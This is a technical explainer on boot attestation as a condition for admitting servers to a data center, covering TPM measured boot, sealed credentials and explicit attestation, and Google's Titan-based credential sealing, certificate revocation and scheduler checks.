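# Boot attestation as a condition for joining a data center: machine admission, credentials and the cost of repeated checks

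## What a server proves when it boots, and how a credential can depend on it

In boot attestation, one computer gives another signed evidence of the firmware and operating system it loaded at start-up. Some operators of large data centers require this evidence before admitting a server. A server gets no credentials or work if it cannot produce the evidence, or if the evidence does not match what the operator expects. The evidence comes from security hardware inside the server, typically a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard chip that stores measurements of software, signs them and protects keys.

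A server that returns from repair and requests to rejoin its cluster may have changed in several ways. A technician may have replaced the motherboard, and with it the firmware and the TPM, or installed a new network card with its own firmware. The disk may hold last month's kernel, the core of the operating system, with a vulnerability that the operator has since patched everywhere else. Someone may have left a debugging mode on or set the machine to boot from an external drive. Any of these changes can be innocent or malicious, but the server appears on the network under the same name and address either way. The operator also needs an up-to-date record of what the machine should contain. Google revises its hardware model of a machine after repairs that swap parts, according to its paper *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024).

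Under a zero trust policy, the repaired server gets no rights from being on the internal network, whereas an older style of network security would let it back in for that reason. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, lists among the policy's tenets that network location alone does not imply trust and that no machine is inherently trusted. The operator therefore has to find out what the server is running before granting it any rights.

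### Measured boot

The TPM cannot find this out alone, because it has no view of the processor or the memory. Garrett, in *What does Remote Attestation buy you?*, a conference talk, described the resulting puzzle: the operating system could tell the chip what is running, but the operating system is the thing in doubt. The way out is to start earlier, with code that runs before the operating system exists. Each layer of the start-up process computes a hash of the next layer, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if a single bit of the input changes, and sends it to the TPM before handing over control. On a typical server the chain runs like this:

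1. A small piece of start-up code hashes the main firmware.
2. The firmware sets up the hardware and hashes the bootloader, the program that finds and starts the operating system.
3. The bootloader hashes the kernel, together with the options that it passes to the kernel.
4. The kernel starts ordinary programs. Boot measurement usually ends here.

This works because the firmware records the bootloader's hash before the bootloader starts running. A malicious bootloader can record a false hash for the kernel, but it runs too late to falsify its own hash.

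Nothing measures the first start-up code, so the owner has to trust it on other grounds, such as its being in read-only memory. If that code is bad, every later measurement is suspect. The chain also covers only the main processor. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies the TPM, points out in its *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) that disk controllers, management controllers and graphics accelerators are computers too. These often come from different suppliers, and each can have its own root of trust, a component whose measurements and signatures everything else relies on.

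The TPM keeps the hashes in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record the boot. It can only extend them, by this rule:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means that the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. A restart clears the register.

A toy example shows the effect by replacing SHA-256 with a rule that multiplies the old register value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the approved firmware, bootloader and kernel measure 412, 350 and 638, and an attacker alters the bootloader so that it measures 351.

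| Step | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement after attack | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 000 | none | 000 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 350 | 122 | 351 | 123 |
| Kernel | 638 | 420 | 638 | 451 |

The register ends at a different value even though the kernel is identical in both cases. Order also matters, since measuring the approved kernel before the approved bootloader would give 060. Under the toy rule, a malicious bootloader that has left the register at 123 could hide itself by reporting the kernel as 607 instead of 638, and the register would end at 420, the value for the approved boot. With SHA-256, which the real rule uses, nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating value.

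A final value of 451 shows only that something changed. Segall's course slides, *Authentication and Attestation*, explain that the value cannot reveal whether the change updated a date or added a rootkit, which is malware buried in the operating system. So the firmware and the operating system also keep an event log, which lists each measurement and what it refers to. The log sits in ordinary memory, where an attacker can edit it. To detect edits, a checker replays the log by applying the extend rule to each entry in order, then compares the result with the register. In 2016, on the blog mjg59, Garrett argued for using the register only to validate the log, and then judging each entry separately. Such a policy still works when the loading order changes harmlessly, and it can accept more than one kernel option, such as one that names the main disk and another that names a fallback.

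A successful replay rules out later tampering with the log, but it does not show that the entries were true when the firmware and bootloader wrote them. According to *Attestation Security*, from the documentation of the open-source attestation tool Keylime, the TPM does not guarantee that the entries are true, so the checker has to establish trust in each layer before believing what that layer recorded about the next.

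### Secure boot

Measured boot only records what a server loads, so a server with an unapproved kernel starts normally, and any consequence comes later, when somebody reads the record. With secure boot, the firmware checks the next component's digital signature against a list of accepted signers before running it, and blocks the component if the signature is missing or invalid.

The record is useful even on a machine with secure boot. An attacker can install an old bootloader with a known vulnerability, and secure boot will let it run because an authorized vendor signed it years ago. Keylime reports that attacks of this type have succeeded and have been hard to remedy, because revoking the old signing keys would stop many systems from booting. Comparing the recorded hash with a list of current bootloaders catches the substitution without revoking anything. The record can also confirm that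 secure boot was working properly. According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, the host check in the Azure cloud covers whether secure boot was active and whether its databases of accepted and revoked signatures were correct.

### Quotes, endorsement keys and reference values

A remote checker needs the PCR values in a form that the server's own software cannot forge. It sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The TPM signs the nonce together with the chosen PCR values, producing a signed statement called a quote. An attacker cannot pass off an old quote as new, because it contains an old nonce. The TPM signs with an attestation key, which is restricted so that it cannot sign an imitation quote made outside the chip.

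The attestation key might still belong to a program that imitates a TPM. Every real TPM has a unique endorsement key, which the manufacturer puts there. Many chips also carry a manufacturer's certificate for this key; if there is none, Microsoft notes, a certification authority can rely on the public half of the key directly. The endorsement key usually decrypts and does not sign, so the authority encrypts a secret that the chip can recover only if it holds both that endorsement key and the attestation key. When the server returns the secret, the authority knows that the two keys are in the same chip.

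A genuine chip can still be in the wrong machine, because the endorsement certificate contains nothing about the server. The Trusted Computing Group left this information out deliberately, since its designs also have to protect the privacy of people who own laptops. According to Keylime, a data center operator can fill this gap by keeping an inventory that maps each server to its TPM key, or by buying servers with a manufacturer's certificate that links the chip to a serial number. An operator that uses an inventory must update it when the repair shop changes a motherboard, or a healthy server will fail the check.

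The checker also needs reference values, the hashes it accepts as correct for a given machine, to compare the measurements with. An operator that builds its own firmware and kernel can compute them at build time. One that buys servers depends on its suppliers, and Garrett's talk was critical of them: some vendors gave the expected value of the first register in README files, and firmware entries in the event log were largely undescribed. Garrett listed published values for firmware, drivers and operating systems as work still to be done. Without them, a checker can establish that a boot matches the previous one, but not that either boot was good.

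### Who checks, and how recent the evidence is

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, defines standard names for the parties to such a check. The server is the attester, which produces evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and a policy, and issues a result. The relying party, such as a network switch or a job scheduler, uses the result to decide whether to admit the server or send it a job. One service can be both verifier and relying party. The relying party starts by assuming that the attester does not comply, so a missing answer counts as a refusal.

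Results can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the verifier gives its result to the server, which can then show it to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence from the server and forwards it to the verifier, which returns a result. The passport model avoids repeated verification, but a result can remain valid after the server has changed.

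Every design therefore needs a rule about freshness, and a nonce is one way to provide it. Nonces need no clock on the server, but the verifier typically has to keep track of each one it sends. A server with a trustworthy, synchronized clock can include a signed timestamp instead, though many secure environments have no such clock. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a central service that sends out a new identifier at intervals. Each server puts the latest identifier in its evidence, and the verifier has to store only a few recent ones, however many servers it checks. Under any of these methods, the server may change a moment after it signs, so the policy can only limit how old the evidence may be.

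A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the signed measurements can be much older. A server that started 200 days ago can sign today's nonce, and the hashes in its quote will still describe what it loaded at boot.

### Two ways to make a credential depend on the boot

A machine credential is a key pair and certificate that a server uses to identify itself to other servers. A server without a usable credential may still run, but it is useless to the cluster because no other machine will communicate with it. The credential is therefore a convenient place to enforce boot policy.

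In explicit attestation, a verifier checks the server before a credential is issued. The repaired server boots, perhaps from a minimal system fetched over the network, and sends its quote and event log. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, replays the log and compares the entries with its reference values. If everything matches, a certificate service issues the credential. Garrett summarized the procedure for a new server as "Netboot, attest, obtain secrets". The same check can control narrower permissions. Google's job scheduler, for example, runs a version of it before releasing the credentials for a particular task.

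Implicit attestation works by sealing the server's private key. A credential service encrypts the key so that the security chip will decrypt it only when the PCRs hold specified values, and the encrypted key is stored on an ordinary disk. At the next start-up, the operating system passes the encrypted key to the chip, which compares the PCRs with those values. In the toy example, the operator would seal the key to 420. The altered bootloader leaves the register at 451, so the key stays encrypted and the server cannot authenticate.

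In this second arrangement, other servers see a valid signature and infer that the approved software must have booted, without an outside verifier examining a quote. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) calls this implicit attestation and defines it as the successful use of a capability that works only on the right device in the right state. Google (2024) applies the term to the machine credentials that its Titan security chips protect. The relying party must already know that the key is sealed, because a signature made with a sealed key looks exactly like one made with a key from an unprotected file. The Trusted Computing Group therefore requires a trusted party, such as the manufacturer, to vouch for the arrangement.

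With sealing, a server can restart and recover its credential without waiting for a verifier, which matters if a power failure takes down a whole hall at once. But an approved update to anything under the seal changes the registers, so the operator has to seal the credential to the new values before the restart, or the server won't be able to unseal it. To withdraw approval from a vulnerable kernel, the operator has to issue new sealed credentials and revoke the old ones. With explicit attestation, the operator edits the verifier's policy, and the edit takes effect only at each server's next check. An operator can also combine the two methods. Azure issues a credential only after a verifier has approved the host's boot record, and then, according to Microsoft, seals it to specific PCR values.

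### After the boot

Both methods rely on the same measurements, which describe the software the server loaded but not what happened to that software in memory afterwards. The Trusted Computing Group limits the claim to proof of software integrity "as of boot time".

Suppose the repaired server passes its check in the morning, and at noon an attacker uses a flaw in the running kernel to change the kernel's code in memory. The boot chain doesn't measure this change, so the registers stay the same. When the verifier sends a new nonce at one o'clock, the TPM signs the morning's hashes and the server passes again. Sealing a credential doesn't prevent this problem, because the chip already decrypted it in the morning and the operating system, which the attacker now controls, can keep using it. Operators can also measure programs and files as the kernel loads them, but this doesn't detect a change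 made directly in memory. Restarting the server would force a new measurement, but it would also erase the altered memory. Unless the attacker had also changed something on disk that the boot chain measures, the new hashes would match the old ones.

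## Google: machine credentials that open only after an approved boot

Google seals the credentials of its own production servers and has published the procedure in a paper by Jeff Andersen, one of its engineers. *Building core strength* (Farag and Plybon, 2023) introduced the paper to the public. Google last updated Andersen's paper in May 2024. The design applies to machines with Titan, a security chip Google developed. The paper does not give the share of the fleet that has one.

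### Host integrity within BeyondProd

BeyondProd is Google's name for the services and controls that protect programs in its data centers. Most of these programs are microservices, each doing one small part of an application's work. They run in containers, and Borg, Google's cluster manager, starts several billion containers a week. Under BeyondProd, a service decides whether to trust a caller based on the caller's identity, the origin of its code and the state of the hardware it runs on, rather than its network address.

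Host integrity, the part of BeyondProd that deals with the machine, checks the digital signatures on the main firmware, the bootloader, the kernel and the baseboard management controller (a small separate computer that operators use to manage a server remotely). It also checks that each is the version Google intends for that host. On machines that support it, the check extends to ordinary programs and the firmware of peripherals such as network cards.

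A separate control, Binary Authorization for Borg, covers the programs that Borg deploys. It checks, for example, that a second engineer reviewed the source code and that Google's build system produced the program. Neither control is enough alone, because a compromised kernel can interfere with any program running on it, even a carefully reviewed one.

### What Titan does before the processor starts

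Titan sits between a server's main processor and the flash chip that holds the processor's start-up firmware. Google's *Titan hardware chip*, last updated in January 2025, gives the order of events when the power comes on:

1. Titan holds the main processor in reset while it runs its own boot code from read-only memory.
2. That code tests Titan's memory, checks the signature on Titan's firmware and loads it.
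3. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the server's firmware. Until the check succeeds, Titan blocks the processor's access to the flash chip.
4. Titan releases the processor, which starts the server's firmware.
5. The server's firmware can then launch further boot software, measure it and send the measurements to Titan.

Titan can read every byte of the firmware before the processor runs any of it, so the owner relies on Titan's read-only code instead of the processor's first start-up code, which an ordinary TPM depends on. Google calls this first-instruction integrity. It also covers microcode, the low-level corrections that some processors load before their firmware starts.

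### Sealing a credential in five steps

Google's servers authenticate each other before they exchange traffic. Google's internal certificate authority certifies every machine credential, and each server holds the authority's public keys so that it can check the others' certificates. According to Google, the sealing procedure begins with a software update:

1. The automation system that manages the machines starts an update on one of them and sends the intended software versions to the credential service.
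2. The credential service requests a sealing key from the machine's Titan chip. The key comes with a policy, and Titan will use it only if the machine boots the intended software.
3. The credential service compares the policy on the returned key with the versions from the automation system. If they match, it issues a certified machine credential.
4. The credential service encrypts the credential with the sealing key.
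5. The encrypted credential goes onto the machine's disk, where Titan can decrypt it at later boots.

Google does not explain step 3, but the comparison is likely meant to catch a machine that an attacker already controls. Malicious software on the machine might try to obtain a sealing key with a looser policy, such as one that also accepts the old kernel. That policy would not match the intended versions, so the service would issue nothing.

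Google's credential service issues the credential before the machine boots the new software, whereas a verifier that examines quotes has to wait for evidence of the boot. Google can issue it early because a machine can decrypt the credential only after it boots into the approved state. If the update fails and the old kernel starts again, the credential stays encrypted.

At the next start, each layer of the server measures the one above it. Titan, the lowest of four layers, measures the boot firmware, which includes the bootloader. The boot firmware measures the system software, which is either a kernel or a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. The system software measures the top layer, userspace, where background services and workloads run. The operating system gets the credential only if all the measurements conform to the policy, so any server that can use its credential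 has passed this check.

A machine that boots anything unapproved gets no work until Google's management systems trigger an automated repair. The repair must reach a machine that has no usable credential, and the boot-integrity paper does not describe how. Two other Google documents suggest how it might work. In a paper on encryption last updated in September 2022, Google says that some low-level management and bootstrapping services use SSH, a standard remote-login protocol, instead of the company's own authentication system. In an account of its server hardware updated in September 2024, Google says that its latest designs can rebuild an entire machine from a single working Titan chip. None of these documents states how many machines lock themselves out after an update or how long a repair takes.

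### Recovering from a vulnerable kernel

If researchers found a vulnerability in kernel version A, Google would roll out a patched version B and issue every machine a new credential with a policy that only version B satisfies. It would also revoke the old credentials so that other machines would stop accepting them.

In the toy example, kernel A measures 638 and leaves the register at 420. If kernel B measures 641, an approved boot now ends at 423, and Google would seal the new credential to that value. A machine that starts kernel A still arrives at 420, so its Titan chip does not decrypt the new credential. The outcome for each machine depends on whether it has restarted and which kernel it loaded:

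| State of the machine | Old credential | New credential | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted with kernel B | No longer valid | Opens | In the cluster |
| Restarted, but with kernel A again | Opens, but other machines reject it | Stays encrypted | Out of the cluster |
| Not restarted, kernel A still running | Already open, but other machines reject it | Stays encrypted | Out of the cluster |

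Sealing alone would not remove the machine in the last row, because it opened its old credential at its last boot and could keep using it until the next one. Revoking the credential does remove the machine, because the other servers enforce the revocation. Without sealing, though, the machine could then collect an ordinary replacement credential and return with the same vulnerable kernel.

Google does not discuss the timing of the two measures. If it revokes the old credentials before most machines have restarted, it will drop healthy servers from the fleet along with the neglected ones. The longer it waits to revoke them, the longer machines with the vulnerable kernel can receive jobs and user data.

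### Recovering from flaws in firmware, including Titan's own

The procedure for a flaw in the boot firmware is the same, except that Titan takes the measurement itself. The vulnerable firmware still passes the signature check at power-on, but it fails the credential's policy, which specifies the newer version. Titan can also block the installation of firmware that Google has withdrawn. Google notes that this helps against attacks and also against accidents, such as someone reinstalling an old, faulty release.

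A flaw in Titan's own firmware is harder to handle, because Titan enforces the policy. Google handles it with versioned keys. When the chip powers on, its bootloader checks the firmware's signature, reads the version number from the signed image and passes it to a hardware circuit that derives keys. Firmware version X can obtain the keys for X and every earlier version, but not for later ones. The keys are unique to the chip and encrypt every secret sealed to it, including the machine credential.

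The paper does not publish the derivation, but a chain of hashes would have the same property. Suppose the chip holds a secret key for version 10 and computes each lower key by hashing the one above it:

K₉ = H(K₁₀), K₈ = H(K₉), K₇ = H(K₈), and so on.

The hardware gives version 8 of the firmware only K₈. The firmware can hash K₈ to get K₇, but to get K₉ it would have to run the hash function backwards, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

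Each firmware version can use the keys of earlier versions, so a machine can still open what it has sealed after an upgrade. For example, version 9 can open a credential encrypted under the version 8 key. If the upgrade fixes a severe vulnerability, Google then issues new machine credentials under the version 9 key and revokes the old ones. An attacker who puts version 8 back on the chip can open only the revoked credential. The vulnerable firmware cannot raise its own version number, because the bootloader reads the number before the firmware runs.

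This method works only for the part of Titan's code that Google can replace. A flaw in the read-only code that starts the chip would remain after any firmware update.

In the newer Titan document, Google calls the number a security version number and says it rises when a release fixes a vulnerability. Google also contributed a similar feature to version 1.83 of the TPM standard, so other manufacturers' chips can tie secrets to their own firmware versions. Google has deployed that standard feature on its latest Titan chips.

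### How Google recognizes a genuine Titan chip

The credential service acts on signatures from Titan chips, so it must be able to identify genuine chips. Google starts by giving each chip an identity at the factory. According to Google, an automated handler does this in a secure room at the contractor that packages and tests the chips, with nobody present.

The handler contains another Titan chip, called a Scribe. The new chip generates a secret with its own random number generator and burns it permanently into its fuses. It derives a key pair from the secret and puts the public key into a short record. The Scribe signs this record but never receives the secret. Google stores the signed record in a registry. When a new machine joins the production network, Google's systems look up its Titan chip's public key there.

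A thief could use the Scribe's signing key to endorse fake chips. The Scribe holds the key only in memory that loses its contents without power, so unplugging the device erases the key. Each time it starts, the Scribe has to fetch an encrypted copy from a Google service, and only that Scribe can decrypt the copy.

Once in service, a Titan chip uses its unique key to endorse its signatures, and the endorsement includes its firmware version. Google says this helps stop an attacker from rolling a chip back to old firmware and passing it off as current. Because Google keeps its own registry, it avoids some of the trouble that buyers of ordinary TPMs have with missing or uninformative manufacturers' certificates. But the arrangement is of little use to outsiders, who would have to trust that Google's registry is correct.

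### From the machine's credential to a program's credential

A machine credential identifies a server, but most requests in Google's data centers pass between programs. Google protects these requests with Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS), which requires both ends of a connection to prove their identities before they exchange data. Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017) explains how programs get their certificates, and Google states that the paper was correct as of December 2017.

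ALTS certificates form a chain that starts with the Signing Service, whose public key is on every Google machine. The Signing Service signs master certificates, which machines and Borg's controllers hold for long periods. Each holder uses its master certificate's private key to sign handshake certificates, which it presents when it opens a connection. Machines need new handshake certificates much more often than new master certificates, so signing the handshake certificates locally keeps the load on the Signing Service low.

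Borg divides machines into groups called cells, each with a central controller, the Borgmaster. A program gets its workload credential in four steps:

1. The Borgmaster uses the credential of the machine it runs on to open a secure connection to the Signing Service.
2. It creates a master key pair for workloads, and the Signing Service signs the corresponding certificate.
3. When somebody submits a job, the Borgmaster checks that this person or service may run jobs under the requested identity. It then assigns the job to a machine and issues a handshake certificate and private key for it.
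4. It sends both to the Borglet, the Borg agent on the chosen machine, over a connection on which both sides have authenticated themselves.

The boot measurement takes effect in step 4, where the machine needs its own ALTS credential to authenticate its end of the connection. Google's BeyondProd document confirms that a machine can decrypt this credential only after host integrity has verified the boot. A server with the wrong kernel therefore never receives the keys for the programs it would have run.

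The workload certificate identifies the service, not the machine, so that Borg can move the service or run copies of it elsewhere. When the service sends a request to another service, the recipient gets no measurements of the caller's machine. It has to rely on the certificate having come from Borg, which could deliver it only to a machine whose credential had opened.

Google also limits what a compromised server can do with its master key. Every production machine holds a policy file that lists who may issue certificates for which identities, and Google checks it at each new connection. The policy allows the Borgmaster to issue workload certificates. If an ordinary server signed a certificate for a powerful service it had no right to represent, other machines would reject the certificate.

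### Certificate lifetimes and the revocation list

Google has published approximate lifetimes for these certificates twice. The later figures are in its encryption paper of September 2022, where Google gives six hours for what it calls simply "machine certificates". That lifetime fits the handshake certificates in the earlier paper.

| Certificate | Replacement interval, December 2017 | Replacement interval, September 2022 |
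|---|---|---|
| Machine master certificate | Every few months | Not given |
| Machine handshake certificate | Every few hours | About 6 hours |
| Workload certificate | About 2 days | About 48 hours |

When Google revised the encryption paper in April 2025, it left out the lifetimes altogether, so the current intervals may be different.

In 2017, many of the certificates on Google's production machines had a replacement interval but no expiry date, because Google wanted to avoid outages caused by clock faults. If the certificates had expiry dates, a server whose clock had jumped ahead by a year would treat other servers' valid certificates as expired and reject their connections. A faulty time source that set the wrong time on thousands of servers at once could stop large parts of the network from working.

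Google used a revocation list instead. Each certificate contains a 64-bit number: 8 bits give the category, such as human or machine, and the other 56 identify the certificate. A central service compiles the revoked numbers into one file and pushes it to the machines that use ALTS. Compression reduces the data from several hundred megabytes to a few. Each machine checks its local copy whenever it opens an ALTS connection, without having to contact a central server.

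With this design, a revoked machine can still connect to other machines until they receive the new list, and Google does not publish how long that takes. According to the paper, machines check the list when a connection starts, and Google keeps connections open for long periods to save computation. The paper does not say whether a revocation closes connections that are already open.

### Renewal without a new measurement

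A server renews its handshake certificate frequently, but renewal does not require a new boot measurement. The server's operating system got access to the master private key at startup and can sign new handshake certificates with that key for as long as the server runs.

A server may boot an approved kernel and then, the next day, an attacker may take control of it through a flaw in the running system. If the server replaces its handshake certificate every six hours, it will do so 120 times over the next 30 days. In the same period, the Borgmaster will reissue the certificates of a long-running job on that server about 15 times. All these renewals succeed because the attacker controls a machine whose credential is already open. Renewal therefore does not shorten the exposure time, which is the longest time a machine can keep its access after it stops meeting the policy.

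Google replaces handshake certificates every few hours for a different reason. They contain long-term encryption keys that a machine uses for many connections, and frequent replacement means that a thief who steals one can decrypt only a few hours of traffic. When Google reissues workload certificates, it can withhold them from a machine that it has revoked since the last issue, but somebody first has to notice that the machine is compromised.

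Replacing the master certificate is closer to a new check because it can involve a new sealed credential. Google's papers do not say whether a routine replacement happens only after a restart. If it can happen without one, Titan would compare the new policy with the measurements from the last boot. That comparison would detect an outdated kernel but not an attacker who had tampered with memory since then.

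It is also unclear whether the credential could be used on another computer after the boot. Google states that a machine's credentials stay tied to its own Titan chip, even when an attacker has full control of the operating system. That is true of the encrypted copy on disk, which no other chip can decrypt. But the boot-integrity paper refers to a decrypted credential that becomes available to the operating system. If the private key is then in ordinary memory, an attacker who controls the operating system could copy it to another computer and use it until Google revoked the credential.

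Google does force a new measurement in one situation. Some cloud customers rent a whole physical server and control everything that runs on it. Before the next customer gets the machine, Google fully power-cycles it and confirms that the measurements are as expected.

### Tampering with the connection between the chips

Titan and the main processor are separate chips connected through the motherboard. Someone with physical access could insert an interposer, a device that reads or alters the signals between the two chips. Google includes such attackers in its threat model because they might obtain the machine's decrypted credential. The paper reports that Google was working with the industry on a remedy based on Caliptra and two Trusted Computing Group interfaces, the TPM and the DICE Protection Environment (DPE).

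Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that manufacturers build into the same package as a processor. An attacker would have to open the package to get between the two, which is much harder than reaching a connection on the motherboard. DPE lets Caliptra hold identity keys that the server's software can use without possessing them.

Google worked on the remedy with its competitors. In March 2023, the Trusted Computing Group's *New TCG Work Group formed to overcome malicious attacks against data centers* (2023) named Andersen and Microsoft's Dennis Mattoon as co-chairs of the work group responsible for it. The work group's draft, *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), appeared in May 2026. In the draft design, the built-in root of trust measures the earliest firmware and derives an identity key from the result. The server's software uses that key to open an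 encrypted session with the separate TPM, and the TPM can release a secret only in sessions that use the same key. Substituting different firmware changes the key, so the TPM will not release the secret.

The design also needs a trustworthy verifier elsewhere on the network to decide whether this processor belongs with this TPM and whether the software is legitimate. A sealed credential still needs this remote check, but at the time when the operator creates it. The draft does not cover attackers who open a chip's package or exploit unknown bugs in approved software. It also leaves open how to carry secrets over to a new version of the early firmware. Google's practice of issuing new credentials with each update would be one answer.

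The draft is not a finished standard and carries a warning against designing products from it. Its public review ran from June 4 to August 3, 2026, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Resource Archives*. By January 2025, Google's newer servers already used built-in roots of trust to defend against interposers, according to the company's Titan document, which does not give the number of servers that had them.

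### Newer chips and a common way to issue certificates

Google is also replacing some of the hardware. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the company was preparing to deploy OpenTitan in its data centers later in the year. OpenTitan is a root of trust whose design outsiders can inspect and test, which they cannot do with a proprietary chip. The first version can check boot signatures that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Google has begun work on a second version that would extend this protection to attestation. The CHIPS Alliance, the industry group behind Caliptra, has also added two post-quantum algorithms in version 2.1 of that project.

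Google's sealing procedure depends on a chip that Google designed, and the industry has lacked a common way to issue operators' own certificates to other companies' devices. A CHIPS Alliance conference program (2026) lists an October talk by Andersen and Fabrizio Damato of AMD on a specification for this. A device would create a new key pair and send a certificate request that ties the key to the device's attested identity and measured state. An operator could then check what the device had loaded before deciding whether to certify the key, without a separate integration for each supplier.

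## Google: the job scheduler's challenge before work is assigned

A server that can use its sealed credential has shown that its main processor booted approved software. Many servers also contain other processors, such as the one on a SmartNIC, a network card that runs its own firmware. That firmware can have a known vulnerability even when the main processor runs the right kernel. The Titan chip beside the main processor would still decrypt the credential unless something also measured the card's firmware and passed the result to Titan.

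Sealing a second credential to the card's firmware would let the card prove its own state, but nothing would combine its result with the server's, or reveal that a server had no card or a card from another machine. Google therefore has its job scheduler check the whole machine before giving it work. The scheduler challenges each root of trust that takes measurements and compares all the answers with a policy for that specific machine. Google describes the method in its 2024 paper on remote attestation, which uses the term "disaggregated" for machines with several roots of trust.

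The framework is at least two years older than this version of the paper. In *Platform Integrity Attestation at Scale*, a talk to firmware developers, Andersen (2021) said its main goal was to recover from firmware vulnerabilities across a large fleet without repeating the engineering work for every type of device. The framework also had to keep the data centers highly available, which explains several of the choices below.

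### What the policy contains

The policy is a signed, machine-readable file with an entry for each root of trust that takes measurements. Each entry has six items:

| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Trusted root certificate | Identifies whose signatures to accept, so a counterfeit device fails |
| Hardware identity | Identifies the individual root of trust, so a genuine card from another server fails |
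| Firmware identity | Gives the expected version of the root of trust's own firmware |
| Expected measurements | Give the correct result for each boot stage that the root of trust reports |
| Component name | Distinguishes this root of trust from the others in the machine |
| Physical location | Directs automated repair systems to the right part of the machine |

The file as a whole carries a signature and a revocation serial number, a unique number that lets Google withdraw the file later.

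The firmware identity covers the root of trust's own code, rather than the code it measures. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the root of trust's code could make the device report whatever measurements the policy expects. To address this, Google follows the DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) specification. The manufacturer certifies a permanent key in each device, and that key certifies an alias key specific to the device and the firmware image it is running. The alias key's certificates contain the device's serial number and a measurement of its firmware, so anyone who checks a signature learns which device made it and what firmware the device had. Once Google has fixed a flaw, it can reject signatures from the old version.

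Fenner and Andersen, both Google engineers, explained in a 2024 talk that ordinary TPMs gained a comparable ability only with the features Google contributed to the standard.

A policy can cover more than the items listed in Google's paper. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) divides a cloud operator's policy into hardware and software parts. The hardware part can include whether a device passed through the supply chain correctly and whether it is in the expected data center. In Google's policy, location refers only to a position inside the machine.

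### From the hardware model to a signed policy

Google's control plane, the software that manages the fleet, derives each policy from two records. The first, the hardware model, lists the roots of trust that a machine should contain, and Google creates it when assembling or repairing the machine. The second lists the software the machine should have and which root of trust should measure each piece. The control plane combines the two records, signs the result and writes it to the machine's disk or other permanent storage. It generates a new policy whenever the intended hardware or software changes.

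If a technician replaced the network card in the repaired server, the new card would fail the check even if nothing were wrong with it, because the old policy names the old card's root of trust. The control plane has to update the hardware model, sign a policy that names the new card and revoke the old policy. After that, the server would fail the check if the old card were put back.

This arrangement depends heavily on the control plane. If it signs a policy with the wrong kernel in it, every verifier will accept that kernel. Google similarly says that attestation is only as good as the infrastructure that builds the software. A matching hash proves that the machine loaded the intended program, but that program could still contain malicious code that somebody inserted before the build.

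### The check, step by step

When Google's scheduler considers a machine for a job, the check runs as follows:

1. The verifier fetches the policy from the machine that it is about to check.
2. It checks the policy's signature with a public key stored on its own machine, and looks for the serial number in its own copy of the revocation list.
3. It sends a request with a nonce for each root of trust. The baseboard management controller, or another component in the machine, passes the requests on and collects the signed replies.
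4. It confirms that each signature leads back to the root certificate in the policy, that the hardware and firmware identities match, and that the reply contains the right nonce.
5. It compares the measurements for each boot stage with the expected ones.

The management controller needs no special trust for this task. It cannot forge a reply, because it lacks the signing keys, and it cannot reuse an old one, because the nonce would be wrong. A compromised controller could refuse to deliver a reply, but then the machine would fail the check.

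In the toy example from the previous section, suppose Google replaces kernel A, which leaves the main processor's register at 420, with kernel B, which leaves it at 423. Google signs a new policy with 423 as the expected value and revokes the old policy.

| Kernel that booted | Policy on the machine | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| B | New | Passes |
| A | New | Fails, because the register holds 420 |
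| A | Old | Fails once the verifier has the updated revocation list |
| B | Old | Fails, because the policy expects 420 |

A machine that has run kernel A for months without a restart is in the second row if the control plane has already given it the new policy. The challenge detects it at once, whereas a seal would have no effect until the next boot. The second row also includes healthy machines that have the new policy and are about to restart into kernel B, so Google has to coordinate the kernel and policy changes. The last row is also an innocent fault, in which the update installed the kernel but failed to deliver the policy.

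Google does not explain how the verifier confirms that the replies come from the machine it is talking to. A compromised server could present a healthy neighbor's policy and forward the nonces to that neighbor, whose roots of trust would return valid signatures. The compromised server's machine credential might prevent this, because it identifies the server when the server opens a connection, but Google does not say in the paper whether the scheduler compares that identity with the hardware identities in the policy.

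### Why no outside service takes part in the decision

The machine being checked stores the policy for its own check, so the verifier does not have to query a policy database each time. Although the machine is not yet trusted, the signature guards against edits to the policy file, and the revocation list guards against the substitution of an older one.

The verifier also avoids querying a key server or a revocation service. Google puts the public keys for checking policies in its machines' base operating system image. It sends out the revocation list through the system it already uses for other credentials, and that system can also deliver urgent updates during an incident.

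A rough calculation shows why Google uses local copies. Suppose the scheduler had to contact a policy database, a key server and a revocation server for every decision, and each was available 99.9% of the time. If they failed independently, all three would be available at once 0.999³ = 99.7% of the time. The scheduler would be unable to assign work for about 26 hours a year, even if nothing else went wrong. With local copies, an outage of any of these services delays updates but doesn't stop the scheduler.

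The drawback is that withdrawing approval takes time, as it does with revoked machine credentials. A machine with the old kernel and the old policy still passes at any verifier that has not yet received the new list. Replacing a compromised policy-signing key would probably take longer than revoking one policy, because the keys come with the operating system image.

### Extending the method to other companies' hardware

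Google uses internal interfaces for these checks and has contributed to open equivalents. These include the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a protocol that devices use to prove their identity and report their firmware, and Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers remotely. In *add designs/redfish-spdm-attestation.md*, Sun (2024), a Google engineer, proposed a way to offer SPDM checks through Redfish in OpenBMC, an open-source project for management controllers.

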